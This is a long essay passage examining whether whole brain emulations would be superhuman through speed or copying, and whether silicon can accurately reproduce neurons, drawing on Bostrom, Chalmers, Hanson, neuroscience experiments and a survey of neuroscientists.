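A living person can also gain abilities from a connection to a computer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge remarked that somebody with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He was arguing that people could become superhuman by working more closely with computers, without anybody building an artificial mind. If he was right, an emulated person with a calculator and a search engine is superhuman in the same way as a living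 person who has them. A direct link to her simulated neurons would be quicker than a keyboard. Engineers would still have to design the link, but they could probably connect it more easily than they could wire up living tissue, because they could read and change any value in the model without surgery.

Other improvements would require changes to the mind itself. Engineers would have to redesign her circuits to give her a larger working memory, a new sense or the ability to picture objects in four dimensions. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thinks that people will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines. One route he describes is to scan the brain, load the result into a computer and then enhance it. Enhancing it may be much harder than loading it. Hanson assumed that engineers would for a long time be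 able to make only small adjustments to emulated brains, because a brain is too tangled to improve much without understanding it.

An accurate emulation starts with human-level arithmetic, recall and working memory, and somebody must work to improve them. The argument from hardware rests on the opposite assumption, that it would take work to hold them down to a human level.

### What a fast mind could do

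That leaves speed and copying as the main ways in which an emulation might be superhuman without extra engineering. Both correspond to forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes three. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the first as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The second, collective superintelligence, consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many general fields. The third, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's wiki entry *Quality superintelligence*.

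The word "typical" makes the first form easy to reach, since an emulation of a person with ordinary abilities would qualify if it ran fast enough. Bostrom's examples, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints, are still impressive. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Bostrom also imagines an emulation at the lower speed watching a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. This is a slight exaggeration, since a cup falls one metre in 0.45 seconds, which the emulation would experience as about 75 minutes.

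At 1,000 times real time, which Hanson thought might be typical, a mind would do 1,000 days of thinking, or about 2.7 years, in one day. If it started learning Mandarin on Monday morning, it could be reading novels in the language by Tuesday. It would experience as much study time as anybody else and find the language just as hard.

Vinge doubted that greater speed alone deserves to be called superintelligence in the full sense. He used the name "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks like a person but faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that, which he admitted was hard to describe. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. Presumably it would not, because lack of time isn't what keeps a dog from understanding something like fractions.

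People can make up some of the difference by writing things down and building on what they have written. A person who can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head can do it on paper, and a person who can't follow a proof today may be able to follow it after a year's study. More time gives people new abilities, though nobody knows whether there are ideas a human brain could never grasp, however long it had.

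There is even an argument that quality reduces to speed. Given enough paper and time, a person can carry out any computer program by hand, so she can produce any answer a cleverer machine would. Suppose a chess program that plays like a grandmaster needs a billion steps to choose a move, and she takes ten seconds over each step. The move would take her 317 years, but less than three hours if her mind ran a million times faster.

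But she doesn't understand chess any better than before. She has no idea why the move is good, and she could follow the program without knowing that it was about chess. This is Hofstadter's argument with a person in place of the circuits. The skill belongs to the program and does not spread to whatever carries out the steps. Somebody would also have to write the program first, and nobody has a program for a mind much cleverer than a human being.

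Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats speed and intelligence as independent, so that a mind that is only faster is no more intelligent. He calls a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human AI+, and considers which methods of building a human-level machine would lead to it. Some methods are "extendible", meaning that designers can easily improve them to get a more intelligent system. A learning program is probably extendible, since its designers can improve the way it learns. Having children is not, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same problem, because making an accurate emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers concludes that emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+". Emulated researchers on fast hardware might still invent another route to AI+ much sooner than living researchers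 could.

Bostrom and Chalmers largely agree about what a fast emulation could do, but differ over whether to call it superintelligent. Chalmers offers a way to avoid the word by comparing abilities one at a time. On that approach, a fast emulation is superhuman at anything with a deadline, such as chess against the clock or breaking a code before the enemy changes it. It has no advantage at untimed tasks that people already perform perfectly. AI Impacts gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which a machine can only play faster or more cheaply than people do. Extra time helps with tasks between these extremes, up to a point that depends on the person.

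In his answer on whether programs would become superintelligent, Hofstadter said he thought human intelligence is bound up with the speed of human thought. If our reflexes had been ten times faster or slower, we might have developed quite different concepts for describing the world. An adult emulated at a higher speed would already have her concepts, so this wouldn't apply to her at first. But after a few subjective decades among people and objects that seemed barely to move, she might well think differently from anybody who has ever lived. The emulation would still be accurate, in the sense that her original brain would have changed the same way with the same experiences, although no living brain could have had them.

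### Many copies of one person

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded companies and the scientific community, but by 2014 he accepted a group as a collective superintelligence as long as it far outperformed anything that exists now. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, such a group is especially good at work its members can divide up and do at the same time, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.

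Copying an emulated person is an easy way to enlarge a group, but a simple copy adds little. A thousand copies that start from the same file, with the same random numbers and the same view of the same virtual room, will all think the same thoughts. To get more from them, their owner has to give them different tasks, or at least different surroundings.

Suppose he does, and asks all of them to solve a problem that the original has a 5 percent chance of solving in an afternoon. If the copies' attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

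1 − 0.95^n

which comes to 99.4 percent for 100 copies. That is a large improvement, and nobody has made any of them cleverer. But if the original has no chance of solving the problem, the formula becomes 1 − 1^n, which is zero for any number of copies. A thousand fast dogs are in the same position as one. The attempts also won't be fully independent, because copies of one person share her education, her habits and her blind spots. A team of 100 different people would often do better. And somebody has to recognise the right answer when it appears, which is easy for a crossword and difficult for a theory of history.

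One person running at 1,000 times real time gets as much done in a day as a thousand copies at ordinary speed, if the copies can divide the work. She is far ahead of them on work that can't be divided, such as a proof in which each step depends on the last, because only one copy could work on it at a time. Her disadvantage is that she ages nearly three years in a day. The copies would have to talk to each other to combine what they learn, since the first emulations, as Bostrom conceded, could not exchange it directly.

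Hanson's imagined economy still relies heavily on copies. He expected most emulated workers to be copied from a few hundred unusually productive people, and many to be short-lived copies that do one job for a few hours and then stop. No individual would be much cleverer than the cleverest people alive today, but the economy as a whole would grow so much faster than ours that biological humans could hardly take part in it. It would certainly be superhuman at producing things, but whether it would be a collective superintelligence depends on how much credit one gives to its organisation.

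### Waiting for the outside world

A fast mind still has to wait for bacteria to grow, parcels to arrive and other people to reply. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law, which says how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction w of a project consists of waiting and a mind does the rest s times faster, the whole project goes

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

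times faster. Take a project of 100 days, of which ten go on waiting for laboratory results. At 1,000 times real time, the 90 days of thinking shrink to just over two hours. The ten days of waiting do not change. The project takes about 10.1 days and goes 9.9 times faster, and even an infinitely fast mind could not get past ten times. A mind at only ten times human speed would finish in 19 days, so the first tenfold increase in speed saves 81 of the 90 days that any increase could save.

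For the emulated person, those ten days of waiting would last 27 years. She would probably want to pause herself or work on something else. With enough projects, her total output could still be enormous, but she couldn't finish any one of them sooner than its experiments allow. She might be able to redesign the project to depend less on the outside world, by replacing some experiments with simulations or running all the experiments at once.

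If she has a body, some of her waiting will be for it to move. *Superintelligence 5* mentions two ways for a fast mind to cope with a slow world: being very small or living in a virtual one. Small limbs can move back and forth more quickly than large ones. Hanson estimates that a body suited to a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would be about two millimetres tall.

The same limit applies to a more dramatic prediction that Chalmers discusses, called the speed explosion. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff put it forward in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996, in an article that he later marked as obsolete. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that the designers are themselves emulations or AIs that run on the latest chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. Since

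2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop this eventually. A factory would slow it much sooner. If each new generation of chips needs three months to manufacture, then no doubling can take less than three months, however fast the designers think, and speed would at most double four times a year. That would still be very quick by today's standards.

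### Whether an unused advantage is a limitation

An owner can remove the speed advantage with one setting. After calculating each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, the computer waits until a tenth of a millisecond of real time has passed before it starts the next. Removing the copying advantage is even easier, because the owner can simply not make copies. An emulation can therefore match a person in both respects, if anyone can build an accurate one.

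The waiting is a deliberate limitation, so a defender of the strong reading could say that it confirms the argument. But a computer only just fast enough to run the model in real time doesn't need the setting, so its owner has not restrained it. Vinge mentioned a more extreme case, which he thought far-fetched, in which a human-level mind would be "literally slow" because its hardware was less powerful than a brain.

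Choosing not to improve a mind isn't the same as limiting it, even if, as the defender might reply, the owner could have bought a faster computer. Most people could do better at their jobs if they took stimulants or slept an hour longer, but nobody would say that they are deliberately holding themselves back by not doing so.

Copying, pausing and backup are also a problem for the strong reading, because an emulated person can't do any of them herself unless somebody gives her access to the controls. These powers belong to her owner, and they make her more useful to him without making her better than other people at anything. Of the advantages that come with every emulation, only speed is plainly an ability of the mind, and an emulation on a slow enough computer doesn't have it. So "necessarily" is too strong, at least for any mind that copies a brain.

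The weak reading is much easier to defend, because owners would have good reasons to use the speed. Running an emulation twice as fast takes roughly twice as much hardware for half as long, so an hour of her thought costs about the same at either speed, until communication between the chips becomes the bottleneck. An employer who can get the same work sooner for the same money will usually do so. AI Impacts argues more generally that machines that do most work better or more cheaply than people would be worth at least as much as the whole labour market, and that their makers could keep a good part of that value. It considers this step relatively uncertain, because social or legal consequences could cancel the incentive.

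Vinge thought that competition would defeat most attempts at restraint. He expected that any safety rules strict enough to make a machine safe would leave it clearly less able than machines without them, so people would prefer the dangerous ones. A speed limit seems especially likely to be dropped for this reason, because removing it takes no research, only a change to one line of the program and perhaps more electricity.

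He also argued that a human-level mind might run faster than a brain from the beginning, because he expected its software to be tricky enough that it would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. If the same holds for emulation, because scanning and understanding a brain take longer than building a big enough computer, the first emulated person could run faster than a living one from the day she starts.

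There would also be some reasons to run an emulated person at an ordinary pace. A nurse, teacher or negotiator spends the day with people who talk at human speed, and would gain little from thinking a thousand times faster. An emulated person might also ask to run slowly so that her children don't seem to stand still when she visits them. These reasons apply only to some jobs and people, and an owner who followed them during the day could still turn the speed up at night.

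## Whether silicon can copy a brain exactly

Everything an emulated person could gain from speed and copying depends on somebody building an accurate emulation, and some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that silicon can provide one. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as accurate. There are at least three standards a copy might meet:

- The same spikes: given the same input, every neuron in the copy fires at the same moments as its counterpart in the brain.
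- The same statistics: in each situation, the copy's neurons fire at the same average rates as the brain's, vary as much, and have the same tendency to fire together.
- The same behaviour: the copy differs from the person no more than she differs from herself from one day to the next.

Matching every spike is probably too strict a standard for an exact copy, because even a living brain would probably not repeat its own spikes if it could be run twice from the same starting state.

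### What one extra spike does

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, measured how far a tiny disturbance spreads through the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in anaesthetised rats. They injected small pulses of current, shaped like the ones that synapses produce, into single neurons in the area that handles signals from the whiskers. Then they counted how often a pulse led to an extra spike within 5 milliseconds. From 40 cells, and published figures for the strength of synapses, they estimated that a signal from one neuron makes a receiving neuron fire an extra spike about 1.9 percent of the time. Each neuron sends signals to roughly 1,500 others, usually through several synapses each, so one extra spike causes on average

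1,500 × 0.019 ≈ 28

more. The margin of error is wide, at plus or minus 13, but even the bottom of that range is far above one, the point at which a disturbance starts to grow instead of dying out.

If each of the 28 spikes caused another 28, and so on, there would be about 17 million extra spikes after five rounds. In practice, some of the extra spikes come from neurons that suppress others, so the disturbance levels off, but by then the pattern of spikes is very different from what it would have been. London and colleagues calculated that this makes each neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) between otherwise identical runs.

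They checked the estimate by triggering single spikes in one neuron and recording from its neighbours. Across 13,000 attempts in ten cells, the neighbours' firing rate rose by 0.03 to 0.065 spikes per second in the first 10 to 20 milliseconds after a triggered spike, compared with a predicted 0.04 to 0.08. Anaesthesia might have changed the results, but the team thought its effect on the figure of 28 was probably small, because neurons in this area respond similarly in awake animals.

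If someone could run a brain twice from the same state with the same input, the two runs would soon differ. Synapses release their chemicals partly at random, so a neuron would fire in one run and not in the other, and soon the spikes would differ all over the cortex. Nobody can run this test on a living brain, but Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, ran it on a detailed computer model of rat cortex, and random release made the runs diverge rapidly. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect a copy to match a brain more closely than the brain would match itself.

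Some spikes are much more repeatable than others, though. In the same model, weak sensory signals could briefly overcome the divergence and produce reliable spike times. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* reports something similar in animals. When a whisker touches an object, neurons in one layer of the cortex respond with millisecond precision and very little noise. An accurate copy would need to match the timing of these spikes, even if its activity soon diverged from the original's.

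A digital emulation, unlike a brain, could repeat its earlier activity spike for spike if its owner restarted it with the same random numbers and input. Researchers would find that useful, but it wouldn't make the emulated person better at anything.

### Matching statistics and behaviour

London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably uses a rate code, in which the average firing of many neurons carries the information and the exact time of each spike matters little. A neuron would need a large, sudden jump in voltage to time a spike to within a millisecond despite the cortex's noise. Such jumps occurred about once every three hours in each neuron they recorded.

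Students taking the University of Cambridge's 2025 engineering exam *Control & Computation in Living Systems* had to judge whether this argument is sound. The argument is open to doubt. London and colleagues acknowledged that sudden jumps may be more common in awake animals, and that neurons in laboratory dishes can produce precisely timed spikes without such jumps. They also accepted that timing matters when a stimulus changes quickly, as in the touch recordings. The rate code is more plausible for slower processes, such as deciding where to go on holiday.

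If the exact spikes often don't matter, a brain can do the same thing twice with different spikes. *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network* describes a model network that represents its stimulus steadily while its individual spikes vary a lot. Similarly, two polls of different voters can give nearly the same result.

The copy's firing statistics have to match the original brain's in each situation, not just on average. Two people could have the same average firing rates across the whole cortex even though only one of them speaks Finnish. An accurate copy of the Finnish speaker must respond to the Finnish word for "bread" with the same neurons she does.

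Behaviour is easier to test. Suppose a woman's average reaction time varies between 240 and 260 milliseconds from day to day. A copy that averages 255 milliseconds would pass, but one that averages 150 would fail because it is too fast. The standard therefore excludes superhuman abilities as well as poor ones. But a mere simulation could pass any limited set of such tests, so researchers would also need evidence about the copy's inner activity.

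A copy could meet both standards and still live a different life from the original. *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* (Knauer and Stüttgen, 2019) reviews experiments in which stimulating a single neuron in the cortex had measurable effects on movement and perception. One random spike might therefore determine whether somebody notices a faint knock at the door. If the copy notices and the original doesn't, they may spend the evening differently, and after a year they may have different friends. But if the original could live that year twice, her two lives might diverge just as much.

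### Storing a voltage as a number

The voltage of a neuron varies continuously, while a computer can store only a limited number of digits, so a digital copy has to round the voltage. The rounding error can be extremely small. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values. Spread over a range of 100 millivolts, they are 0.0015 millivolts apart, so rounding is never off by more than 0.0008 millivolts. That is nearly 3,000 times smaller than the lower of London and colleagues' figures for the brain's own variation.

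A program that updates the voltage 10,000 times per second of brain time also rounds it 10,000 times, and the errors could add up. The leak in the neuron's membrane prevents this. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, each step multiplies any existing error by 1 − Δt/τ. With a time step Δt of 0.1 milliseconds and a τ of 20 milliseconds, that is 0.995. Even if every rounding error r pushed the voltage in the same direction, the total could not exceed

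r × (1 + 0.995 + 0.995² + ...) = 200 × r

or about 0.15 millivolts, which is still less than a tenth of the brain's own variation.

An error of that size will occasionally make a neuron fire when it otherwise wouldn't have, which will change the copy's later spikes, but the brain's own random events would have changed them anyway. Errors smaller than the noise may therefore do no harm to the statistics or the behaviour, as long as they aren't all in the same direction. If a modeller set every neuron's firing threshold 1 millivolt too low, the error would be smaller than the noise, but all the neurons would fire too often and averaging wouldn't correct it. Getting the equations and their settings right is much harder than storing enough digits.

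The programmers would also have to add the brain's noise, using random numbers. Without it, a copy with perfectly precise neurons might still vary from one attempt to the next about as much as a person does, because variation doesn't come only from noisy parts. In *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons of a model network follow fixed rules, yet they fire as irregularly as if by chance, even when no noise reaches them from outside.

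The physicist Roger Penrose raised a more radical objection in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The logician Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding can't come from running a program, and he suggested that it depends on unknown physics involving quantum processes in the brain. If he were right, silicon minds would be worse than people at mathematics. The standard reply is that Gödel's result applies only to consistent rules, and that mathematicians, who make mistakes, can't prove their own reasoning consistent either. The physicist Max Tegmark also calculated in 2000 that the quantum states Penrose proposed would collapse within about a ten-trillionth of a second in a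 warm brain, far too soon to affect a spike. Few neuroscientists seem to share Penrose's view.

### What a neuron does besides spiking

Other objections concern whether a computer could model enough of the brain's processes, even if it could model any one of them. In a passage quoted in *Sims and Vulnerability*, Anders Sandberg lists several conditions that brain emulation depends on. One is "scale separation", which means that below some level of detail, only the overall effect of the small parts matters. Weather forecasters rely on it when they use air pressure and ignore the path of each molecule.

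Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the brain is hard to copy because neurons do much more than send all-or-nothing electrical pulses, and because other cells affect them too. Some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that drifts through membranes and acts on nearby cells whether or not a synapse connects them. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as the startle response. ATP, the molecule that supplies a cell with energy, also carries signals between cells. Blood flow may influence neurons as well as feed them.

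Cao argues that, because of how the brain evolved, the chemistry that processes information is inseparable from the chemistry that keeps cells alive. A substitute material would have to do all these jobs at once, and very few materials could. She thinks it likely, for example, that no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does, even though the brain's colour has no function.

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith made the related argument that a computer and a brain can be alike only in a coarse description of what they do. A cell's chemistry takes place in water at the scale of millionths of a millimetre, where heat keeps every molecule in violent random motion. The cell works by nudging that motion in useful directions, and nothing in a transistor resembles this.

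Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, argued in 2025 that brains have no sharp division between hardware and software. He gave the example that some neurons may fire partly to deal with harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Chips don't make these by-products, so programmers would have to simulate their build-up, or the model would lack the firing they cause.

These problems are serious for an artificial neuron placed in living tissue, because its neighbours will respond only to real nitric oxide. They are less serious for a program that models the whole brain, which can simulate the neighbours too and represent the gas by its concentration at each point, with an equation for how it spreads. According to *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving people for possible revival, some researchers would not accept such a program as an emulation. They think the parts must physically act on one another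 as the brain's parts do, which might require neuromorphic hardware.

Cao also replies that a complete molecular model of a brain may be possible in theory, but not with the time and space people will ever have. Kelly makes a similar point about resources. Cao's argument is convincing if individual molecules matter, but much less so if averages are enough. A process can probably be left out if its effects are smaller than the noise and have no consistent direction. Many of Cao's examples have a consistent direction for minutes or hours, so a good model would have to include them, though perhaps only as averages. Cao has doubts about reproducing a whole mind in other materials, but she is agnostic, or even optimistic, about narrow abilities.

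The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that thinking can't be independent of the material that does it, because all real information processing uses energy and the amount depends on the material. Even a simple model of a human brain would draw megawatts on conventional chips, far more than a brain uses. But energy use doesn't change how an emulated person answers a question or whether she remembers a face, so Thagard's argument bears more on whether anybody would build her than on whether she would be an accurate copy.

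### Replacing neurons one at a time

The best-known argument on the other side is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He imagines replacing one of his neurons with a silicon chip that does exactly the same local job. Converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and the chip's results back into electrical and chemical signals. He then replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can use an ordinary digital connection instead of converters. As the patch of silicon grows, it uses chemical signals only at its edges, and eventually every neuron is a chip. If glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells, such as astrocytes) play an important part, he replaces them too. His behaviour stays the same at every stage.

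Chalmers wanted to show that consciousness would survive the change. The claim about behaviour is simpler, since if every part does what the old part did, so does the whole. But he assumes that suitable chips are possible, which Cao disputes. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and similar materials could do the job. Cao also says that her argument doesn't conflict with Chalmers's conclusion about consciousness. The thought experiment therefore can't show that silicon can copy a brain.

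A chip that replaces a living neuron has to wait to send its spike until the neuron would have fired, even if it can compute the response sooner. Suppose the neuron takes 5 milliseconds to respond to its input, and the chip can compute the same response in a thousandth of a millisecond. If the chip sends its spike immediately, the spike reaches the next neuron almost 5 milliseconds early. Other signals that should arrive with it are still on their way, so the next neuron may not fire. The early spike would also disturb learning. Many synapses grow stronger when a signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weaker when it arrives just after, so a shift of a few milliseconds can reverse the change.

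Two chips side by side can exchange signals in billionths of a second, but they also have to wait, because what they should do next depends on spikes that living neurons haven't sent yet. Even if only one living neuron remained, the chips that depend on it could get no more than a few milliseconds ahead without predicting when it would fire. That neuron would slow nearly all the other chips too, because signals can travel between almost any two parts of the brain in a few steps.

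Once silicon has replaced every neuron, engineers could speed up the whole brain at once. But in Chalmers's version, the silicon brain is still connected to a body. If that body is living, the reflexes that keep the person upright would no longer match the speed of her legs, and she would need to learn to walk again or move into a fast virtual body.

The delay in each chip is deliberate, but during the replacement it is there to make the chip work, so it isn't a deliberate limitation in the sense used in the argument from hardware. Similarly, a heart pacemaker could send out thousands of pulses a minute, but setting it to 70 doesn't hold the patient back. Once the last neuron has gone and the person has moved into a virtual body, the delay no longer serves that purpose, and keeping it would be a deliberate limitation.

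### What neuroscientists think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists where the brain keeps long-term memories and whether a digital copy could reproduce them. Between August and October 2024, 312 people responded, and 230 of them finished the survey. Of the 312, 33 were experts on the physical traces of memory, and the other 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

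Of the respondents, 70.5 percent agreed that the structural basis of memory "primarily consists of lasting changes in neuronal connectivity and ensembles of synaptic strengths", rather than molecular or subcellular details. They disagreed much more about the level of detail needed to read a memory. A majority thought it would require capturing structures about 500 nanometres across, but not the arrangement of atoms within molecules. There was no clear consensus about the sizes in between.

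Only 45.6 percent of respondents agreed that someone could in theory read a specific memory from a complete snapshot of the brain's structure, including its molecules, and 32.1 percent disagreed. Many thought other information might also be needed, most often a record of the brain's changing activity (46.5 percent), while 5.2 percent chose quantum-level properties.

The survey's definition of a whole brain emulation required its responses to be "indistinguishable" from the original's, which is close to the standard of matching behaviour. Respondents then gave the chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour, under two conditions:

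| What the builders have | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| A map of the animal's brain, and recordings of activity from other members of its species | 40 percent |
| A map of the animal's brain, and recordings from its own brain cells | 62 percent |

The rise from 40 to 62 percent suggests that much of the doubt is about missing information, which would be a problem for a copy in any material. Medians can also hide disagreement. On the related question of whether a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent.

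The median respondent also gave the emulation of a human brain a 10 percent chance by 2075, an even chance by 2125 and a 90 percent chance by 2200. Only 10.3 percent of respondents put the chance of this ever happening below 10 percent. That figure should have been much higher if most neuroscientists believed that digital hardware could never do what a brain does.

But the people who answered may not be typical. Only 12.1 percent of the memory experts and 7.3 percent of the conference group responded, and people who build computer models of brains may be more inclined than others to think such models can succeed. One of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preserving brains. Still, the invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply. *Divergent philosophical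 commitments in neuroscience*, a global survey of the profession, describes the idea of uploading a mind as "far-fetched" in its introduction. Neither survey can settle whether silicon is good enough, but Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues' results make it hard to claim that neuroscience has ruled it out.

### Different without being better

Even if the objections are right and silicon can't copy a brain exactly, a silicon mind wouldn't necessarily be better than a human one at anything. If Penrose is right, it would lack an ability that people have. If Thagard is right, it would need far more power. Seth's main concern is consciousness, and a machine that behaved exactly as a person does but felt nothing would be just as good as that person at every task. If Cao is right, engineers would have to choose between a model too slow to be useful and one that leaves things out.

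A model that leaves things out could be better than the original by accident. As neurons use energy, a chemical called adenosine builds up in the brain and makes people sleepy. Coffee keeps them awake by blocking its effects. If programmers forgot to include adenosine, the emulated person might never feel sleepy. Her superhuman stamina would come from a mistake in the model rather than from the speed or precision of transistors. Her memory would probably suffer, since sleep helps the brain store memories. Most accidental changes to something as complicated as a brain would probably do harm.

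The objections do help the strong reading of the argument from hardware in one way. If accurate emulations are impossible, that reading loses its best counterexample, an accurate emulation on a computer just fast enough to keep up with a living brain. Any silicon mind as capable as people in every respect would then have to work differently from a brain. It would probably be better than people at many things, as AI Impacts argued about the first human-level machine, but AI Impacts' argument rests on uneven progress between skills, not on hardware.

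## Laboratory copies of single neurons

Researchers can compare a silicon copy of a single neuron with the living cell by giving both the same input and seeing how closely their outputs agree. Nobody can yet do this for a whole human brain.

### Fitting a circuit to a living cell

In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues copied two kinds of rat neuron using analogue circuits, in which voltages and currents vary smoothly instead of switching between 0 and 1. One kind came from the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the other from a part of the brainstem that controls breathing. Each type of ion channel has its own small circuit, with settings for how much current the channel passes, the voltage at which it opens and how quickly it responds.

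The hard part is finding the settings, because researchers can't measure most of them directly. The team kept the cells alive in thin slices of brain and used drugs to cut them off from their neighbours. They injected a varying current into each cell's body and recorded its voltage 100,000 times a second. The current mixed sudden steps with chaotic fluctuations, which pushed the cell through many different states. A program then took a little under a second of the recording and searched for the settings that minimised

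C = (1/2N) × Σ [(V_cell − V_model)² + u²]

where the sum runs over N moments in the recording. The first term is the gap between the cell and the model. The second, u, is the strength of a nudge that keeps the model on course during the search. When both are close to zero, the model follows the cell without help. The team then removed the nudge and had the model predict the cell's voltage from the injected current alone. They used 60 patterns of current, each 10 seconds long.

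The voltage score in the table is 100 percent minus the model's typical error, expressed as a percentage of the full voltage range. The spike score measures how many spikes coincide in the cell and the model, corrected for chance matches.

| Cell | Test | Voltage score | Spike score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal | Rest of the same recording | 94% | 29% |
| Hippocampal | A different current | 95.5% | 43% |
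| Respiratory | Rest of the same recording | 95% | 71% |
| Respiratory | A different current | 94% | 56% |

Abu-Hassan and colleagues call the responses of copy and cell nearly identical, and the voltage scores seem to support them. But the voltage score is very forgiving about spikes. The full range is 145 millivolts. Suppose a neuron fires ten times a second, with spikes 100 millivolts high that last a thousandth of a second, and a model tracks its voltage perfectly except that it never fires. The model is wrong by 100 millivolts for 1 percent of the time, so its typical (root-mean-square) error is

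√(0.01 × 100²) = 10 millivolts

or 7 percent of the range. It scores 93 percent without producing a single spike. Since neurons communicate mainly by spikes, the spike score is a better guide to whether a copy could take part in a brain.

A low spike score could partly reflect variation in the cell itself. The neuroscientists Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski tested this in 1995 by repeatedly injecting the same current into rat cortical neurons. With a steady current, the spike times drifted between trials, but with a fluctuating current most spikes repeated to within about a millisecond. Abu-Hassan and colleagues used fluctuating currents for much of their test, so a hippocampal cell's responses to the same current would probably have matched each other much better than the model matched the cell.

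The predictions also came from solving the circuit's equations on a computer, not from a chip. To check that the equations describe real hardware, the team recorded the voltage of a simpler chip with known settings and used the program to work out the settings from the recording. The resulting model predicted the chip's voltage very well, but its values for two of the currents that control the sodium channel were nearly twice the true ones. The circuit subtracts one of these currents from the other, so the two errors largely cancelled.

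Many different settings can produce the same neural activity, and recording more of that activity doesn't reveal which settings are right. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general problem in neuroscience in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*. A copy with the wrong settings might match a cell in every test and then behave differently when conditions change, for instance when the person drinks coffee.

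### A deep network in place of a neuron

Abu-Hassan and colleagues injected current only into the cell body. In a brain, thousands of synapses deliver signals all over a neuron's branches, called dendrites, which do some processing of their own. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) studied this richer kind of input in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asking how large an artificial neural network must be to reproduce what one neuron does.

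Such a network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. Beniaguev and colleagues set out to copy a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with 12 types of ion channel in each section of the dendrites. They sent random spikes to the model's synapses, recorded the milliseconds in which it fired, and trained networks to predict the firing from the input.

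A network with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) was enough to copy a simple integrate-and-fire neuron. The cortical cell needed seven layers of 128 units each, and the 2021 journal version gave a depth of five to eight layers. When the team removed the cell's NMDA receptors, one layer of 128 units fit it equally well.

An NMDA receptor is a channel that opens when the transmitter glutamate arrives, but magnesium ions block it while the local voltage is low. It passes much current only if nearby synapses have already raised that voltage, so the effect of one signal depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. In the model, the NMDA current fades over about 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for a faster type of receptor. An artificial network needed only four hidden units to copy a single branch with nine of these synapses, so much of the depth needed to copy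 a whole neuron is probably due to the way many branches combine.

The seven-layer network accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated the first as more likely to contain a spike 99 percent of the time. This measure makes the network look more accurate than it is, because spikes are rare. The network for the integrate-and-fire neuron scored even higher, but at the cut-off the team chose, it wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 percent of the milliseconds without one. That makes two false spikes a second for a neuron that fires 2.1 times a second, although some may be real spikes predicted slightly early or late.

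The authors' institute, the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, puts the cost of simulating one cortical neuron at about 600 to 900 point neurons in ELSC's *In the Spotlight*. Just passing signals between seven layers of 128 units takes at least

6 × 128 × 128 ≈ 98,000

multiplications for every millisecond of brain time, and about as many additions, or some 2 × 10^8 FLOP/s. For the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex, this comes to about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, nearly twice what El Capitan can do. It leaves out the input layer, which has to read every synapse.

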